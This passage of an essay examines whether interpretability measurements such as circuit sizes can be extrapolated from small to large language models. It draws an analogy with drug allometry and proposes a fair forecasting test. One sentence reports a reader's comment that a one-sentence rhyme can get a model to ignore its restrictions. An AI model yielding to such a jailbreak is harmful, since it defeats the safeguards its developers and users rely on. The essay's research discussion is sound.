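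|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.90 | 0.998 |
| Count the final layer's computation | 0.70 | 0.66 to 0.72 | 0.998 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.57 to 0.63 | 0.994 |
| Adjust the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.54 to 0.61 | 0.999 |
| Tune settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.52 | 0.49 to 0.54 | 0.998 |

The warm-up is the first part of training, when the learning rate gradually rises. Kaplan's group used the same long warm-up for every model, so small models were still warming up when they should have finished training.

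A straight line fitted almost perfectly at every step, including the first, when the exponent was badly wrong. The confidence intervals in the first and last rows are far from overlapping. These intervals measure random error, so they can't show that a method is biased against small models.

Small models cause trouble because they are harder to tune, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026). In models with 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% in models with 134 million. The researchers could not find a reliable scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 settings per size, but they found an accurate one with 256. They also got a reasonable law with each of six ways of counting parameters. This does not necessarily contradict Pearce and Song, because the researchers were predicting loss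 rather than the best model size, and two reasonable fits can have different exponents.

Interpretability researchers usually study models that other people have trained. If the smallest models in a series were poorly tuned, their features and circuits could be unusual for reasons unrelated to size.

### Premise 2: the quantity belongs to the network

This premise is false for most feature counts, which depend on the dictionary, and doubtful for circuit sizes, which depend on the search method and the faithfulness threshold. Researchers also disagree about whether superposition increases or decreases as networks grow. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI companies should have to release small "analog" versions of their models, states that superposition decreases because larger networks gradually give each feature its own direction. *Not All Attention Is Equal* reports the hypothesis that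 superposition gets worse.

All measurements, including those of drug clearance, depend to some extent on the tool used. A flawed tool can still give the right exponent if it is off by the same proportion at every size. If a method finds half of the features in every network, the coefficient will be half its true value, but the exponent will be correct.

An error that changes with network size would bias the exponent. Suppose a method finds 50% of the features in a network with 70 million parameters but only 10% in one with 2.8 billion. The measured exponent would be too low by 0.44. Extending the line to a trillion parameters would then lower the forecast by a further factor of 13 from this error alone.

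Researchers could look for such errors by training networks of several sizes on artificial data with known features and checking what share of those features the method finds. Drug laboratories calibrate their instruments similarly, using plasma samples that contain a known amount of the drug.

### Premise 3: the networks share a design

Mammals have the same organs, but a shared design doesn't guarantee a single scaling exponent. An analysis quoted in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) examined 127 exponents for metabolic rate and concluded that there is no single true exponent. Allometry can still be useful if the differences between species are small compared with the effect of size.

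Networks can differ from one another more than mammals do, because designers are free to replace any part. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) reviewed more than 50 studies and found that mixture-of-experts models, sparse models and models that look up external documents often depart from the usual scaling laws. If a company switches to one of these designs as its models grow, a line fitted to its small models will mix the effects of size and design.

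The natural reply is to compare only networks from one family. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) examined how well this works for one simple component, attention heads that focus on the previous token. It used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each size trained from different random starting points.

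The heads appeared at about the same time in every model, after roughly 2 billion training tokens. The correlation between two models' training curves averaged 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. The heads' locations were much less consistent, even among models of the same size. Small models may therefore be a better guide to which components a large model will develop, and when, than to where they will be. Trott measured only where the heads directed their attention and did not test what they contributed to predictions.

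"The same circuit" can mean several things. Trott distinguishes circuits that do the same job, develop at the same time, occupy the same position, connect to other parts in the same way or have a similar geometry. A size law must at least compare circuits that do the same job, since otherwise it would compare different mechanisms. Trott hopes that researchers will eventually build a kind of family tree of models that predicts which ones share mechanisms. Drug developers already use ancestry this way when they give more weight to data from monkeys than from dogs.

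### Premise 4: size can be separated from training

The Pythia models all trained on about 300 billion tokens. That is about 4,300 tokens per parameter for the model with 70 million parameters, but 107 for the one with 2.8 billion. Keeping the ratio constant would mean training the larger model on more text. Either way, something besides size changes, much as a child's age changes along with its weight.

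Features change during training. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained a single dictionary on 32 saved versions of the same network to follow individual features over time. Most features began to form after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Around that point, feature directions turned nearly at right angles to their earlier ones. More complex features tended to peak later, although the correlation was modest (0.31). If a larger network has more complex features than a smaller one, more thorough training may therefore be part of the reason.

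Equal training doesn't guarantee equal maturity either. In Trott's study, the larger models developed their previous-token heads slightly earlier than the smaller ones.

Researchers can deal with this by fitting size and training together, using a formula that allows the two to interact. *Skaling* (2026) tested several formulas for loss on 112 high-compute runs that were not used in the fitting. The standard formula, which adds separate terms for parameters and data, had 3.9 times the average error of a formula that combines them differently. Near the best ratio of data to parameters, a simple power law fitted at a fixed ratio did about as well as the better formula. Holding the ratio constant is therefore reasonable for a small study, as long as the target network has the same ratio.

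### Premise 5: no regime change before the target

The longer the extrapolation, the more likely it is to cross a regime change. A typical drug study measures animals from a 20 g mouse to a 10 kg dog and predicts a 70 kg human. The study of Pythia circuits by Tigges and colleagues covered 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and a very large model might have a trillion:

| | Drug study | Circuit study |
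|---|---|---|
| Range measured | 500-fold | 40-fold |
| Distance from largest system measured to target | 7-fold | 357-fold |
| That distance as a share of the measured range, on a log scale | 31% | 159% |
| Error if the exponent is wrong by 0.1 | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Error if the true line bends like the metabolic curve for mammals | 1.2-fold | 2.2-fold |

The animal equivalent of the circuit study would be to measure drug clearance in species weighing 20 g to 800 g and then predict it for a 290 kg pig.

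The fourth row assumes that the line is exactly right for the largest system measured, so it probably understates the error. The last row uses the curve Kolokotrones and colleagues fitted to basal metabolic rates and assumes that the straight line passes through the smallest and largest systems measured. The curve bends only slightly, but it would change the forecast for a trillion-parameter network by more than a factor of two.

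These errors come from a gradual change. An abrupt change could cause far worse errors, and researchers have already seen signs of change within the range they have studied, such as the collapse of factual recall to a single bottleneck in Qwen2.5.

*Position* is more optimistic, arguing that capabilities improve smoothly with size and that methods tested on small models should therefore have predictable effects on large ones. Some apparent jumps come from the choice of measure. In the Delphi models, scores on standard tests stay close to chance until training reaches about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, but the probability the models assign to the right answer rises smoothly before then. As with loss, though, smooth improvement in what a network can do doesn't guarantee smooth change inside it.

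### Premise 6: the error is small enough

A forecast from current data would be very uncertain, as the edge counts for Pythia's copying circuits show. A log-log line fitted to the five models, all measured at the same threshold, predicts a circuit of about 18,000 edges in a network with a trillion parameters, with a 95% prediction interval from about 370 to 900,000. The circuit in the largest model measured has 2,097 edges, so the interval includes both a circuit about a sixth of that size and one more than 400 times as large. The forecast also assumes that the first five premises hold.

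Drug developers often accept a twofold error in predicted clearance. A laboratory making a rough estimate of how much computer time to reserve for an analysis might tolerate a tenfold error, but that error would be too large to support a claim that researchers had found most of the circuits behind a dangerous behaviour.

Whether a forecast is precise enough to be useful depends on its purpose. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) studied loss measurements from four published series of models. For each series, they looked for alternative curves that fitted the data at least as well as the standard one, and extended them to 300 times the largest amount of computation measured. The curves' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

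The disagreement is so large because loss falls very slowly as computation increases. If it falls as the −0.05 power of computation, a 5% reduction in loss requires about 2.8 times as much computation. A small error in predicted loss therefore leads to a large error in the estimate of how much computation is needed.

One reader of *Interpretability through two lenses* objected in the comments that safety failures are often narrow, such as when a one-sentence rhyme gets a model to ignore its restrictions, and that a measure averaged over the whole network would not detect them. Similarly, an accurate clearance forecast would not have revealed the danger of TGN1412.

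Researchers may also not need to extrapolate, because a company can examine its own large network without hurting anyone, whereas measuring a new drug's clearance in humans requires giving it to a person. Trott considers the similar objection that automated tools could analyze each new model, and replies that a theory would still be useful for describing what makes two models alike.

A forecast would also be useful in practice, because fully analyzing a large network is expensive and a company may want to know before training whether it will be able to understand the result. Once the network exists, a few cheap measurements of it could replace much of the extrapolation, as plasma samples do for drug binding.

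### A fair test

Researchers could find out how well such forecasts work by making one and checking it. The test would need these steps:

1. Choose the tasks, the definition of size, the search method and the faithfulness threshold, and publish them.
2. Measure the small networks, including several trained from different random starting points.
3. Publish a forecast for each larger network, with a prediction interval, before measuring any of them.
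4. Measure the larger networks in exactly the same way.
5. Report every result, including tasks for which the method found no usable circuit.

Marin's Delphi models would suit this test well. They follow one training recipe, and Marin has released them with saved versions from partway through training. Researchers could fit a line to the models trained with up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations and test its predictions on those trained with 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³. The amount of training per parameter varies widely, so researchers would need to separate its effect from that of size. It would help that Marin trained models of several sizes at each of the smaller budgets. One model with 6.7 billion parameters was trained on about one token per parameter, while the largest, with 25 billion parameters, was trained on 24 tokens per parameter.

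The choice of small networks affects the precision of the forecast. Lourie and colleagues (2026) recommend using a few widely spaced sizes rather than many similar ones. Errors at the ends of the range tilt the line most, so repeated measurements are most useful there. Researchers who train their own models can repeat the smallest runs with little compute, since 1,024 runs of a network with 34 million parameters take about as much compute as a single run of one with 1 billion.

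Researchers should also check the fitted line before using it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends looking for a trend in the errors, which can show that the slope is changing. Researchers can also remove the largest networks from the fit and see whether the forecast changes. In *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an online tool for exploring loss forecasts, removing the largest runs from the fit makes predictions worse and eventually causes the fit to collapse.

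A forecast should also be more accurate than simple alternatives. One is that a circuit has the same number of components in networks of every size (an exponent of 0), and another is that it always takes up the same share of the network (an exponent of 1). For a network 100 times as large as the biggest one measured, these predictions differ 100-fold. A forecast interval wide enough to include both would be of little use, even if the result fell inside it.

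The intervals need checking too. If researchers publish 90% intervals for 20 tasks, about 18 results should fall inside them, though results from the same network may miss together. The interval for NP-011 would have failed this check badly.

Outside researchers could run this test on open models, but not on the largest commercial ones. The small analog models that *Position* proposes would give them the lower end of the line for a company's models. The company would still have to measure its largest model and publish the result, even if it kept the parameter count secret and disclosed only how many times larger that model was than the analog.
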